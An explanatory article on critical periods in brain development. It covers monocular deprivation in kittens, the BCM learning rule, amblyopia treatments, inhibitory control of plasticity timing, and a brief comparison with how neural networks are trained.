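# Critical periods, developmental plasticity and curricula in biological learning

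## What is a critical period, and how can one be shown to exist?

A critical period is a window in an animal's life during which some experience must occur if a function is to develop normally. If that experience is missing or abnormal during the window, later experience does not fully repair the result. A sensitive period is a window in which an experience has a larger effect than it has earlier or later, but learning remains possible afterwards. Biologists have described such windows in the senses of mammals, in birdsong, and in the bond a newly hatched gosling forms with whatever it first follows, which Konrad Lorenz made famous. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether human language has one.

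These are all claims about plasticity, the capacity of a brain or network to change its connections in response to experience.

### Neurons, synapses and activity

Neurons are cells that send brief electrical pulses down a fiber called an axon. An axon meets another neuron at a synapse, a narrow gap across which the sending cell releases a chemical. At an excitatory synapse the chemical makes the receiving cell more likely to fire a pulse of its own, and at an inhibitory synapse less likely. According to *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987), a single neuron in the visual cortex, the region of the brain's outer sheet that first handles signals from the eyes, may receive 10,000 to 30,000 synapses. Most of them sit on spines, which are tiny projections from the dendrites, the branches that collect a cell's input. Whether the cell fires at a given moment depends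 on the balance of excitation and inhibition across all its synapses.

Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the synapse between them grows stronger. Physiologists later found lasting changes of this kind and called the strengthening long-term potentiation and the weakening long-term depression. Suppose a neuron receives three inputs, two that always fire together and one that fires at random. The paired inputs often make the neuron fire because they arrive together, so their synapses strengthen. The random input mostly arrives while the neuron is silent, so its synapse weakens and may in time disappear. Eventually the neuron responds to the pair and hardly at all to the third input. It has learned a regularity in its surroundings without instruction.

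*Cortical Plasticity* (Buonomano and Merzenich, 1998) reviewed two decades of evidence that experience continuously modifies the maps in adult animals' cortex, with more area going to the inputs that the animal uses most. So a critical period has to be a time when a particular circuit changes in a way, or to a degree, that it will not change later, rather than simply the time before the brain stops being plastic. Knudsen, in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, points out that these periods are properties of circuits, although they show up in behavior.

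One animal therefore has many critical periods. Reh, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Critical period regulation across multiple timescales*, chart them in the mouse, where the periods for touch, hearing, vision and higher functions peak at staggered ages. Even a single brain area can have several, so the critical period for hearing has no single end. *Dynamic Brains and the Changing Rules of Neuroplasticity* reports that in the rat's primary auditory cortex, the period for tuning to the pitch of a sound runs from about day 11 to day 14 of life, and the period for sounds that sweep in pitch runs from about day 25 to day 33.

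### Experience that a species can expect

Greenough and colleagues argued that evolution can leave something important to a window that an animal might miss when the experience needed is so reliable that practically every young member of the species gets it. Any kitten that opens its eyes in daylight, for example, will see edges between light and dark. Genes then need only specify the rough wiring of the visual system, and experience can set the details more precisely than genes could. Greenough and colleagues called this experience-expectant learning, where "expectant" refers to a history of natural selection and doesn't imply foresight. The drawback is that an animal deprived of the reliable experience may be permanently damaged.

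The mechanism they had in mind is overproduction followed by selection. The young nervous system grows more synapses than it can keep, and neural activity determines which survive. The clearest case is outside the brain, in the muscles of newborn rats, where each fiber receives connections from several motor neurons. Over the first two weeks all but one of these connections disappear, leaving an orderly pattern in which each fiber is connected to a single neuron. Some experiments suggest that neural activity determines which connection remains. This mechanism suggests one reason such learning might be hard to reverse, since the synapses that could have supported a different pattern are gone.

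Other information is specific to the individual: where the food is, who is dominant in the group, what the local words are. An animal may encounter it at any age, so no species could evolve a fixed period for learning it. Greenough and colleagues called storing such information experience-dependent learning and argued that it works mainly by forming new synapses in response to the experience. Much of their evidence came from rats housed in groups of about a dozen in large cages, with toys that the experimenters changed daily. These rats had 20 to 25 percent more synapses per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats housed alone. Rats that moved into such cages as adults, even in middle age, also grew larger dendrites.

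One experiment in the review tested whether exercise or stress could explain that result. The experimenters cut the connection between rats' hemispheres and covered one eye during maze training. Because most fibers from a rat's eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, one hemisphere received most of the visual input from the training. That hemisphere grew more dendritic branches than the other. Hormones released during exercise or stress circulate to both sides, so they could not easily have produced the difference.

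The two kinds of learning probably overlap, as Greenough and colleagues acknowledged. Language involves both, because almost every child hears speech but the words differ from place to place. The distinction is still useful for predicting where critical periods occur. They should be most common where the experience is universal and its timing predictable. Learning the streets of a new town, by contrast, should still be possible at fifty.

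### Onset, peak and closure

Researchers usually describe a critical period by its onset, when experience begins to alter the circuit; its peak, when a given experience alters it most; and its closure, when the same experience no longer produces the same change. How steeply sensitivity to experience rises and falls varies from one function to the next.

Whether a critical period has a distinct onset is disputed. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that the one in visual cortex does not. Spontaneous activity in the retina shapes the cortex before the eyes open, and vision shapes it some weeks later, so the standard account has to place a gap in plasticity between the two, starting just when patterned light first arrives. They find this implausible and treat closure, with the permanence that follows it, as the only defining feature. Theirs is a minority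 position against a long tradition of work on what triggers the onset, and it concerns one area of cortex. Still, their argument is a reminder that a flat stretch at the start of a sensitivity curve may mean only that the experimenters measured the wrong thing.

Researchers also disagree about how to define a critical period. For Knudsen, critical periods are sensitive periods in which the experience is essential and its effects are permanent. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, hold that some plasticity remains after a sensitive period closes, but none after a critical period does. They also advise against defining a sensitive period as the age at which experience has its most lasting effect, because other kinds of learning also vary with age and the timing of a window can shift. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of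 Brain Formation* acknowledges that the field has no consensus. A definition by mechanism is more satisfying, but nobody knows the mechanism for most human abilities, whereas researchers can already apply a definition by effect to behavior.

### Testing for a window

To test for a critical period, researchers give several groups of animals the same experience or deprivation for the same length of time, starting at a different age in each group. They then restore normal conditions, wait, and measure which effects persist. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this by closing one eye in kittens. Kittens are most sensitive to the closure within their first two months, and the effect is negligible if it begins after three or four months.

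The experimenter should restore normal conditions before testing, because otherwise the experiment shows only that an animal living in abnormal conditions has an abnormal brain. Testing should also come after a delay, because some effects fade. Another group should receive a different kind of experience at the same ages, because older animals may be slower at everything, and general slowness is not evidence of a critical period in one circuit.

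Deprivation can shift the critical period it is meant to locate. Kittens kept in the dark for their first six, eight or even ten months remain highly sensitive to the closing of one eye, long past the age at which normal kittens become immune. Deprivation in one sense can also affect another. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin describe rodents in which delayed opening of the eyes kept a critical period in hearing open past its usual end. They therefore favor substitution where possible, in which the learner gets the expected type of experience at every age and only the particular example changes. In one such study, infants of different ages looked through picture books of human or monkey faces. Because no infants were deprived of faces, the timing of the critical period should not change.

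Evidence from human deprivation is also hard to interpret because several harms tend to occur together. A child without a responsive caregiver lacks an expected experience and is also under severe stress, which can itself affect the critical period.

The choice of outcome can also mislead. Much of the classic work on vision measured ocular dominance, which is how strongly one eye drives a cell in visual cortex compared with the other eye. Gorzek and Trachtenberg point out that a cell almost wholly dominated by one eye can have normal tuning for depth. We may therefore learn little about what an animal can see from a change that is large, permanent and easy to record.

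### The age confound

Nobody can assign children at random to start a language at 5 or at 20. Researchers have to take people as they find them, and then they run into a piece of arithmetic:

age at test = age of first exposure + years of exposure

Two immigrants, a woman who began learning English at 5 and a man who began at 20, take the same English test at 30. She scores higher, but she has had 25 years of practice and he has had 10, so her extra practice could explain the gap even if starting age had no effect. If we instead test him at 45, when he too has had 25 years of practice, any decline with aging could lower his score. Age at testing is the sum of starting age and years of practice, so if we hold one of the three fixed, the other two still vary together.

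A larger sample doesn't help, which people tend to find surprising. Write F for age of first exposure, Y for years of exposure and A for age at test, and suppose that each has a straight-line effect on the score:

score = k + aF + bY + cA

Since A = F + Y, this is the same equation as

score = k + (a + c)F + (b + c)Y

The data can reveal the two sums in brackets, but not a, b and c separately. Suppose everyone starts from 100 points and loses one for each year that first exposure is delayed, and nothing else matters. The early starter gets 95 and the late starter 80. Now suppose instead that the age of first exposure has no effect, each year of practice adds a point, and each year of age takes one away. The early starter gets 100 + 25 − 30 = 95, and the late starter gets 100 + 10 − 30 = 80. Both sets of assumptions give every possible person the same score, but only the first includes an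 effect of starting early. The second may seem far-fetched for people of 30, but the reason to doubt it is outside knowledge about aging, not the scores.

Higby argues in *Length of residence* that research on second languages has largely ignored the effects of aging, particularly where samples include older adults. About half of the studies that examined length of residence found that it made no difference to at least one of their measures. Practice might stop helping after a while, or decline in older speakers might have cancelled the benefit of more years of residence.

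The effects of starting age and practice can be separated more easily if they aren't assumed to be linear. If practice stops helping after some number of years, people who are all past that point can be compared with less worry about who has had more. Researchers can also look for a bend in the line relating proficiency to starting age. Hakuta, Bialystok and Wiley (2003), in *Critical Evidence*, reasoned that if a window closes at some age, the line should look markedly different on either side of it, and they looked for this in census responses from 2.3 million immigrants to the United States, using age of immigration as the starting age. Gradually accumulating practice or a gradual decline with age would not naturally produce a sharp bend, but a social cause might, because whether immigrants go to school in the new language also changes abruptly with their age of arrival.

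Animal experiments avoid the simple form of this problem because the experimenter can end the exposure. But ending it adds a fourth quantity, the time since the exposure ended. If one kitten has an eye closed for two weeks from week 4, another for two weeks from week 20, and both are tested at week 30, the first has had 24 weeks to recover and the second only 8. To give the second kitten 24 weeks, the experimenter must test it at week 46. A careful study compares the kittens both at the same age and after the same recovery time, and includes normally reared animals of each age for comparison.

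### Bigger, longer, irreplaceable

The claim that the early years are critical can mean several things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that experience has a larger effect early in life than later. For example, rat pups that hear particular tones between days 9 and 13 develop an expanded cortical representation of those tones (Penhune and de Villers-Sidani, 2014, *Time for new thinking about sensitive periods*). Showing that the effect is larger at this age only requires comparing it with the effect of the same exposure at other ages. This comparison doesn't show whether the expansion is still there a year later.

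The claim that an effect lasts is a separate one, and testing it requires a delay before the measurement. Children adopted abroad who stop hearing their first language still carry a neural trace of it, according to studies reviewed by Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin. But a lasting effect is not enough to establish a critical period, because earlier learning can resist later learning without one, which is called entrenchment. For example, someone who learns to type on one keyboard layout at 40 will find a different layout frustrating at 45, though no one supposes that there is a critical period for typing in middle age.

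The strongest claim is that later experience cannot replace what was missed. To test it, a researcher has to supply the missing experience late and in large amounts. A failure after six weeks of training shows only that six weeks were not enough. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes recovery after a missed sensitive period as difficult "without tremendous effort", so the boundary between a sensitive and a critical period depends partly on how much effort anyone has made. Any claim that nothing can be done is therefore provisional. It can also be true of one part of a skill and false of the whole. Gorzek and Trachtenberg note that adults can learn new languages, yet hold that people who miss early exposure to certain speech sounds permanently lose the ability to tell them apart.

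### Learning in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks also learn by changing connections. A network contains a large set of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one simple unit influences another. During training the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. For example, if the slope for a weight of 0.50 is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast and varied collection. In midtraining, it continues on documents developers have selected. In post-training,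 developers use instructions, human or automated preferences, and rewards to shape how it answers. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during a run, so the same document tends to move the weights less near the end than it would have near the middle, regardless of what the network has learned in between. Anyone looking for a critical period in a network has to separate the effect of that schedule from the effects of earlier learning, and account for the additional training that follows material seen early.

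## Why does covering one eye in infancy do lasting harm?

A kitten that spends its first months with one eye closed is almost blind in that eye when it opens, although the eye itself is healthy. Hubel and Wiesel reported this in 1963, and their procedure, monocular deprivation, became the standard experiment on critical periods. Wiesel recalled in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981) that they had been puzzled by children born with a cataract, or clouded lens, who often still saw badly after surgeons removed it. Adults who have had cataracts for years usually see normally after the operation.

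### One eye closed

Hubel and Wiesel sewed the lids of one eye shut. A closed lid lets some light through, but no shapes. Wiesel estimated that it dims light about threefold, whereas Mitchell and Maurer (2022), in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, put the dimming at several factors of ten. In either case, the damage comes from the loss of pattern.

After about three months, the experimenters reopened the eye, lowered an electrode into the visual cortex and recorded from one cell after another while showing patterns to each eye in turn. They placed each cell on a seven-group scale of ocular dominance (described in Cang, Fu and Tanabe, 2023, *Neural circuits for binocular vision*). Cells in group 1 respond only to the eye on the opposite side of the head, cells in group 7 only to the eye on the same side, and cells in group 4 equally to both, with the other groups in between. The experimenters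 judged the responses by hand, so the scale is rough, but the effect was too large for that to matter. In a normal cat, about 84 percent of cells respond to both eyes. In an early study of deprived kittens, only 1 of the 84 cells recorded responded to the eye that had been closed (count repeated in Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013, *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*).

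The lateral geniculate nucleus relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. The cells there that received input from the closed eye shrank, but they still responded briskly when that eye, once open, saw something. This ruled out the eye and the nucleus as the site of the fault, which left the connections from the nucleus to the cortex.

Behavioral tests match the recordings. *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods* (Mitchell, 2025) describes kittens trained to jump from a platform onto whichever of two trapdoors carried vertical stripes. One kitten had an eye closed from day 34 to day 71. With its good eye, it looked at both doors and jumped to the correct one. The next day, using only the newly opened eye, it couldn't see whether a trapdoor right in front of it was open or shut, and had to feel for it with a paw.

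Closing one eye of an adult cat for three months had no effect on the cortex. In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) then measured more exactly when kittens are susceptible. Susceptibility began suddenly near the start of the fourth week of life, stayed high until some point between the sixth and eighth weeks, and disappeared by about the end of the third month. At the peak, closing the eye for three or four days was enough to cause a lasting loss.

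The end of that window was less certain than its start. Mitchell and Maurer point out that the estimate of its end rested on a single cat, tested 16 months after the closure began, when it had had a long time to recover with both eyes open. Later experiments found effects when closure began at eight or nine months but none when it began at twelve, though they included only a few animals at the older ages.

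The critical period also differs between properties of the same cell. Nigel Daw and colleagues raised kittens with one eye open and everything moving in one direction, then switched both the open eye and the direction of motion at the same time. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that was open after the switch but preferring the direction seen before it. The critical period for direction had ended while the one for ocular dominance was still under way.

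Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye closed for only nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived with both eyes open for four years. It seemed blind in that eye at first and slowly regained its use, but the eye's acuity remained at best half that of the other, and most of the monkey's cortical cells still did not respond to it. Opening the deprived eye and closing the good one, which forces the animal to use the deprived eye, works better, but only if done early. When experimenters did this at three or six weeks, nearly all the cells they recorded came to respond to the eye that had been closed first. At one year, two and a half years of forced use changed nothing. Yet closing an eye for the first time at one year still somewhat changes which eye a monkey's cells respond to, so the cortex can remain vulnerable to new damage after it can no longer recover from earlier damage.

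### Competition between the eyes

An eye closed in infancy loses most of its connections with cells in the visual cortex only if the other eye is open, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. If it could, closing both eyes would harm each eye's connections at least as much as closing one. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (Voss, 2013) reports that in kittens with both eyes closed from birth, more than half the cells still responded to both eyes, though they were sluggish and abnormal in other ways.

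Hubel and Wiesel also covered kittens' eyes in alternation, so that each eye was used but the two never worked together. Almost every cell then responded to only one eye, about half to each. Cutting an eye muscle to give the kitten a squint had a similar effect. Both eyes had been used, so disuse cannot explain the loss of cells that respond to both. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for each cell.

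A simple learning rule can produce this competition. Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed it in 1982, and it is known by their initials as the BCM rule. For each synapse,

change in weight = η · x · y · (y − θ)

Here x is the activity arriving at the synapse, y is the cell's response, and η is a small learning rate. Active synapses strengthen when the response is above the threshold θ and weaken when it is below. A synapse with no input doesn't change, because x is zero. The threshold changes with the cell's recent activity, usually as the recent average of y². *Weight dependence in BCM leads to adjustable synaptic competition* explains that without this moving threshold, strengthening could run away, because a stronger synapse produces a larger response, which strengthens the synapse further.

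In a simple example, a cell has one synapse from each eye, both of weight 1. Half the time a pattern appears and each eye sends a signal of 1. Otherwise nothing appears and each eye sends 0. The cell's response y to the pattern is 1 + 1 = 2. The average of y² is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so θ is also 2. Because the response equals θ, the weights don't change and the cell stays binocular.

Now close the right eye. It no longer signals the pattern, but its cells keep firing at random, so suppose that it sends a steady 0.2. The response to the pattern drops to 1.2, and θ soon falls as well, to about 0.74. Since the response is now above θ, the left eye's synapse strengthens until the cell again responds at about 2 and θ has climbed back to about the same value. By then the left synapse has a weight of about 1.8, while the right one is still near 1. From here on, two things keep happening:

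- When the pattern appears, y = 1.8 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. This equals θ, so neither synapse changes.
- When there is no pattern, y = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, far below θ. The left eye is sending nothing, so its synapse stays the same. With η at 0.1, the right eye's synapse changes by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.2 − 2) = −0.0072.

The closed right eye's noise is too weak to drive the cell by itself, and the open left eye keeps the threshold high. The right eye's synapse therefore weakens a little every time the scene is blank and eventually shrinks to almost nothing, while the left eye's synapse rises to a strength of 2 and compensates for the loss. The open eye would send some noise too, but its synapse would recover whenever a pattern appeared.

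When both eyes are closed, nothing keeps the threshold θ high. The response stays at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and θ falls to 0.16, so the noise is no longer below the threshold and neither synapse weakens.

The same rule removes binocular cells when only one eye is open at a time. Ignoring noise, suppose one synapse happens to start at 1.1 and the other at 0.9. The cell responds at 1.1 when the first eye is open and at 0.9 when the second is. The threshold is the average of y², which is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01. The first response is above the threshold and the second is below it, so the stronger synapse grows and the weaker one shrinks until the cell responds to one eye only. A small initial difference determines which eye that is, so across thousands of cells each eye ends up with about half.

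The rule also predicts, surprisingly, that closing an eye's lid should weaken its synapse more than silencing its retina completely. If the right eye's retina sends nothing instead of noise, x is zero, and its synapse keeps its weight of 1 however long the silence lasts. In the circuit model from *Synaptic plasticity onto inhibitory neurons as a mechanism for ocular dominance plasticity*, closing an eye removes its visual signal but leaves background activity, and that eye's synapses weaken. Cynthia Rittenhouse and colleagues tested the prediction in kittens in 1999, using tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, to silence one eye. A brief closure of the lid weakened the cortex's response to that eye more than the same period of silence did.

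Silencing an eye still does harm, because the open eye's synapse climbs to 2 in the example, leaving the silenced eye with a smaller share of the cell even though its own synapse is intact. *Bidirectional synaptic mechanisms of ocular dominance plasticity in visual cortex* describes an alternative to the BCM rule, in which a cell that receives too little input strengthens all its synapses together. It reports that excitatory synapses in young rats did become stronger after experimenters silenced one eye. Because closing an eye and silencing it have different effects, researchers have since tried silencing the good eye as a treatment.

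The kitten experiments support competition more firmly than they support this particular equation, because a different principle can also account for the results. Hunt and colleagues reproduced the effects of normal rearing and six abnormal kinds, including one eye closed, alternating closure and squint, using a network that learns to represent images with as few active units as possible. The equation also has no term for age, so it would let an adult cat lose an eye's connections just as a kitten does. Something else must end the critical period, probably including the maturing of inhibitory cells.

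### Children with squints and cataracts

Amblyopia is poor vision in an otherwise healthy eye, caused by abnormal visual experience in childhood. Do Amaral Júnior, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) give three causes in *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal- and Lateral-Eyed Mammals With Induced-Binocular Vision Dysfunction*: a squint, which points the eyes in different directions; unequal focus, which blurs one eye's image; and an obstruction such as a cataract. Most estimates of its prevalence are between 2 and 5 percent, but Cheloni and Barrett (2026), in *Binocular Vision Anomalies*, cite recent reviews that put the figure nearer 1.4 percent. Children with amblyopia tend to read more slowly and to have trouble with fine hand movements, but a large British study found no effect on their later education or employment.

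Babies with dense cataracts are the closest human parallel to the kittens, because surgery ends the deprivation at a known time. Mitchell and Maurer report worse deficits in acuity, the ability to see fine detail, after a cataract in one eye than after cataracts in both, as we would expect if the eyes compete. But children who had cataracts in both eyes do worse on tasks that require combining information across a scene, such as seeing which way a cloud of dots is drifting overall. Competition doesn't explain this. Perhaps the higher visual areas can get the experience they need from one good eye, but get none when both eyes are clouded.

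The period of vulnerability also differs between visual abilities. Terri Lewis and Daphne Maurer argued in 2005, from years of work with such children, that damage to acuity remains possible until about age ten, several years after acuity has normally finished developing. Only deprivation very early in life seems to harm perception of the drifting dots. Depth perception from the two eyes depends on binocular cells and rarely develops normally after a cataract in one eye, even with early surgery.

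Faces are the strangest case. Richard Le Grand, Maurer and colleagues reported in 2001 on people whose cataracts in both eyes surgeons had treated at two to six months of age. After at least nine years of sight they were still poor at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth. Babies can't yet do this as well as adults, so the missing experience came long before the skill would have matured. (The blur that every newborn has is a different matter, and some researchers think it beneficial.)

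Children who gain sight much later are a harder test of how well vision can recover. Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, finds children in India who have been blind since early life from treatable conditions, mostly cataracts. It arranges surgery and follows what they learn to see. Within days of surgery, five patients aged 8 to 17 could match objects by sight, but were close to chance at picking out by sight an object they had just felt. Those retested had improved greatly within days or weeks. Other patients at first saw a picture of overlapping shapes as a jumble of fragments, but could pick out the shapes once the shapes moved. Some children became more sensitive to contrast in the months after surgery, but acuity generally stayed well below normal.

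These groups are small, and it is hard to know exactly how much each child saw before the operation. Still, the results show that some people who miss the first years of vision can later learn to use sight. As far as anyone can tell, the lasting damage is mainly to the ability to see fine detail.

### Patches and games

The standard treatment for amblyopia is glasses, followed if necessary by a patch over the good eye for some hours a day. Patching resembles the switch that Hubel and Wiesel made in their monkeys, but doctors used it long before them. In 1929 the surgeon Claud Worth described 1,729 children with squints and wrote that treatment was "seldom successful" after the age of seven. Mitchell and Maurer regard this as a likely origin of the belief that older children cannot be helped.

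The Pediatric Eye Disease Investigator Group, a North American network, tested that belief in a trial of 507 patients aged 7 to 17, published in 2005. All received glasses if they needed them, and half also received a patch for two to six hours a day with exercises in near vision; the younger ones in this half had atropine drops too, which blur the good eye. The measure was how many gained at least two lines on an eye chart:

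| Age and history | Glasses alone | Glasses plus treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | 25% | 53% |
| 13 to 17, all | 23% | 25% |
| 13 to 17, never treated before | 20% | 47% |

The last row suggests that many of the teenagers had already gained what they could from earlier patching, which may explain why the window appears to close at about 13 in the first two rows. The subgroup is small, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes age a poor reason for refusing to try treatment. Most of those who improved still saw less well with the weaker eye.

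Patching the strong eye leaves only the weak eye in use, but the BCM rule gives a reason to use both. When both eyes see the same thing, input from the strong eye can push the cell above its threshold while the weak eye's synapse is active, which strengthens that synapse. If the strong eye is covered, the synapse can't strengthen until the threshold falls. *Molecular mechanisms of experience-dependent plasticity in visual cortex* uses the sliding threshold to explain why cats recover faster with both eyes open than with the good eye closed, though the case of the monkey that spent four years with both eyes open suggests that recovery may be limited.

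Digital binocular therapies apply a related idea to children. A game or film shows each eye a different part of the picture, often with the good eye's part dimmed or blurred, so the child has to use both eyes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative effectiveness of gamified binocular treatment versus conventional patching for amblyopia*, assigned 42 children in Shanghai to play a shooting game or wear a patch. The game group had improved more after one month, but by six months the two groups had improved by similar amounts.

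Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found little or no difference between digital and conventional therapies. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of RCTs on Efficacy of Conventional vs. Emerging* (Martinez-Perez and Oliveira, 2026) found an advantage for digital therapies of 0.02 on the logMAR scale, which is a fifth of a line on an eye chart and too small to notice. *Evaluation of digital binocular therapies for amblyopia after refractive adaptation* (Narayanan, Robinson and Woodhouse, 2026) included only children previously treated with glasses alone, and found a difference of 0.00 across five trials and 225 children. The uncertainty is about one line in each direction, so either treatment could still have a modest advantage.

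Whether the child sticks to the treatment may matter more. In one of those five trials, 94 percent of the younger children stuck to the patch and only 39 percent to the game. Among the older children, 55 percent stuck to the patch and 72 percent to the game.

### Does the deprived cortex take on a new function?

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute the common textbook account of the kitten experiments, in which the open eye takes over cortex that belonged to the closed one. They think neuroscientists make the same mistake in much of what they believe about injury and blindness. They reserve the word "reorganisation" for a change that meets three conditions: an area receives a new kind of input, it performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and the change affects behavior. They argue that no natural case meets all three, even in infancy.

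The kittens do not meet the first condition. Most cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes to begin with, so when a cell ends up responding only to the open eye, one of its existing inputs has become relatively stronger and the cell has acquired nothing new. Striped maps of the cortex don't show this, because they color each spot by whichever eye drives it more, even if the difference is tiny. In mice, researchers have followed single cells that shifted toward the open eye during deprivation and returned to their earlier preference afterwards.

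Wiesel's own anatomical work shows that early closure changes wiring as well as the strength of connections, which Makin and Krakauer's account of the kittens underplays. In the layer of monkey cortex that receives the relay's axons, most cells normally respond to only one eye, and the axons serving each eye end in separate bands about half a millimeter wide. After early closure, the open eye's bands spread over much of the space that the closed eye's axons would have filled, and Wiesel traced the expansion to single axons. If the experimenters switched the closure to the other eye early enough, the shrunken bands grew back. But the expanded bands still carry visual signals to visual cortex, so their function hasn't changed.

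Rewired ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Experimenters diverted axons from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the relay station for hearing. The auditory cortex then developed a map of line orientations, as visual cortex does. The grown ferrets could use their auditory cortex to detect light, and they lost this ability when it was destroyed. Makin and Krakauer accept the result but reply that any sensory area could detect a light, and that no one showed the ferrets using the orientation map. This standard seems demanding, though the rewiring did require surgery.

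People blind from early life provide the most disputed evidence. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and Voss argues that this activity helps them read. Magnetic pulses over the area disrupt their reading, and one expert reader lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. Makin and Krakauer object that the effect of the pulses spreads to other regions, and that some "visual" areas also process touch in sighted people. Both sides, however, doubt that blindness creates new pathways. Newborn kittens have connections from auditory to visual cortex that normally disappear but appear to survive in kittens deprived of vision from birth.

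For critical periods, much of this dispute is about terminology. An early change in the strength of existing connections can be permanent, and a child with an untreated cataract is harmed even if the cortex still performs the same computations. Makin and Krakauer's argument matters more for what early plasticity can achieve, because if they are right, even an infant's brain can only strengthen or weaken what is already there. They point out that most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a young cortex can take over any function.

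## What opens a critical period in the brain, and what closes it?

A learning rule such as BCM explains how one eye can displace the other in the visual cortex, but not why this happens at four weeks of age and hardly at all at four months. Most of what researchers know about the timing comes from mice, in which they can delete or add a single gene and see whether the critical period shifts. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* (Priebe and McGee, 2014) places the mouse's critical period for ocular dominance between about day 20 and day 32 of life. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* (Heimel, van Versendaal and Levelt, 2011) gives six months to eight years for humans. Hensch (2005) notes that the length of the period is roughly proportional to the species' lifespan.

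The usual measure in mice is an index that compares the cortex's response to each eye:

index = (opposite eye − same-side eye) / (opposite eye + same-side eye)

Each half of a mouse's visual cortex responds about twice as strongly to the eye on the opposite side of the head, so the index is normally near (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33. If closing that eye during the critical period halves the cortex's response to it, the index falls to (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0. If the same closure leaves the index at 0.33 in an older mouse, the critical period has ended.

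### Inhibition has to mature first

Inhibitory neurons act on other cells by releasing a chemical called GABA. The enzyme GAD67 makes about 90 percent of it, and a second enzyme, GAD65, makes the rest, working mainly at synapses. In 1998 Takao Hensch, Michela Fagiolini and colleagues tested mice that lacked the gene for GAD65. These mice released too little GABA, and closing one eye did not shift their ocular dominance.

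The experimenters then gave the mice diazepam (Valium), which makes cells respond more strongly to the GABA that reaches them. Closing an eye now had its usual effect. According to Heimel and colleagues, the drug worked whether the mice received it while young or as adults, so a critical period that has never opened does not expire with age. But after the treatment ended, a second course of diazepam could not open the period again. Heimel and colleagues suggest that this is because GABA release helps inhibitory cells form more synapses. A temporary boost would then start a process that continues without the drug and doesn't reverse.

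Fagiolini and Hensch showed in 2000 that diazepam also works in normal mice. If they receive it several days before the usual onset, the critical period opens early. Mice engineered to overproduce brain-derived neurotrophic factor, a protein that helps neurons grow and connect, form inhibitory synapses several days early, and both their critical period and sharp vision arrive early. Early maturation also ends the critical period early, according to *Parvalbumin-Positive Interneurons Regulate Cortical Sensory Plasticity in Adulthood and Development*, so whatever opens the period also seems to start the process that closes it.

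Of the several kinds of inhibitory cell in the cortex, the PV interneuron, a fast-firing cell that contains the protein parvalbumin, appears to matter most here. Its synapses cluster on and around the bodies of excitatory cells, where they can effectively prevent those cells from firing. One piece of evidence is that diazepam can't open the critical period early in mice with a mutation that makes one component of the GABA receptor insensitive to the drug. PV interneurons act mainly through receptors with this component, but it is common throughout the cortex, so this result alone doesn't identify the cell.

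Otx2, a protein that switches on other genes, helps start the critical period. The retina makes it, and it passes from neuron to neuron along the visual pathway to the cortex, where PV interneurons take up most of it and mature as a result. If the retina makes no Otx2, the critical period doesn't begin, but experimenters can start it by putting the protein directly into the cortex. *GABA through the Ages* describes how a sugar chain called polysialic acid also controls the timing by trapping Otx2 in the young cortex. Removing the chain early makes PV interneurons mature early and brings the critical period forward.

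Transplant experiments show that the timing of a critical period depends partly on the age of the inhibitory cells. In one experiment that Heimel and colleagues describe, researchers transplanted immature inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos, 12 to 16 days after conception, into the cortex of young mice. The hosts went through their own critical period and later a second one, which came when the transplanted cells reached the equivalent of about four weeks after birth. This was true whether the hosts received the cells at around 1 day old or around 10 days old.

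For example, a mouse is born about 19 days after conception, so cells from a 14-day embryo are 5 days short of birth. They reach the equivalent of day 28 about 33 days after the transplant. By then, a host that received them on day 1 is 34 days old, and one that received them on day 10 is 43 days old. Both are past the normal end of the critical period. If the host's age controlled the timing, the two would have become plastic again at the same age.

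This result also counts against the idea that only the total amount of inhibition matters. The hosts already had mature inhibition, and the transplant presumably added to it. Heimel and colleagues think it more likely that inhibitory cells of a certain age have synapses with special properties, perhaps being slower or easier to modify. They also caution that PV interneurons may not be the only inhibitory cells involved.

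### Strong inhibition, then a sudden drop

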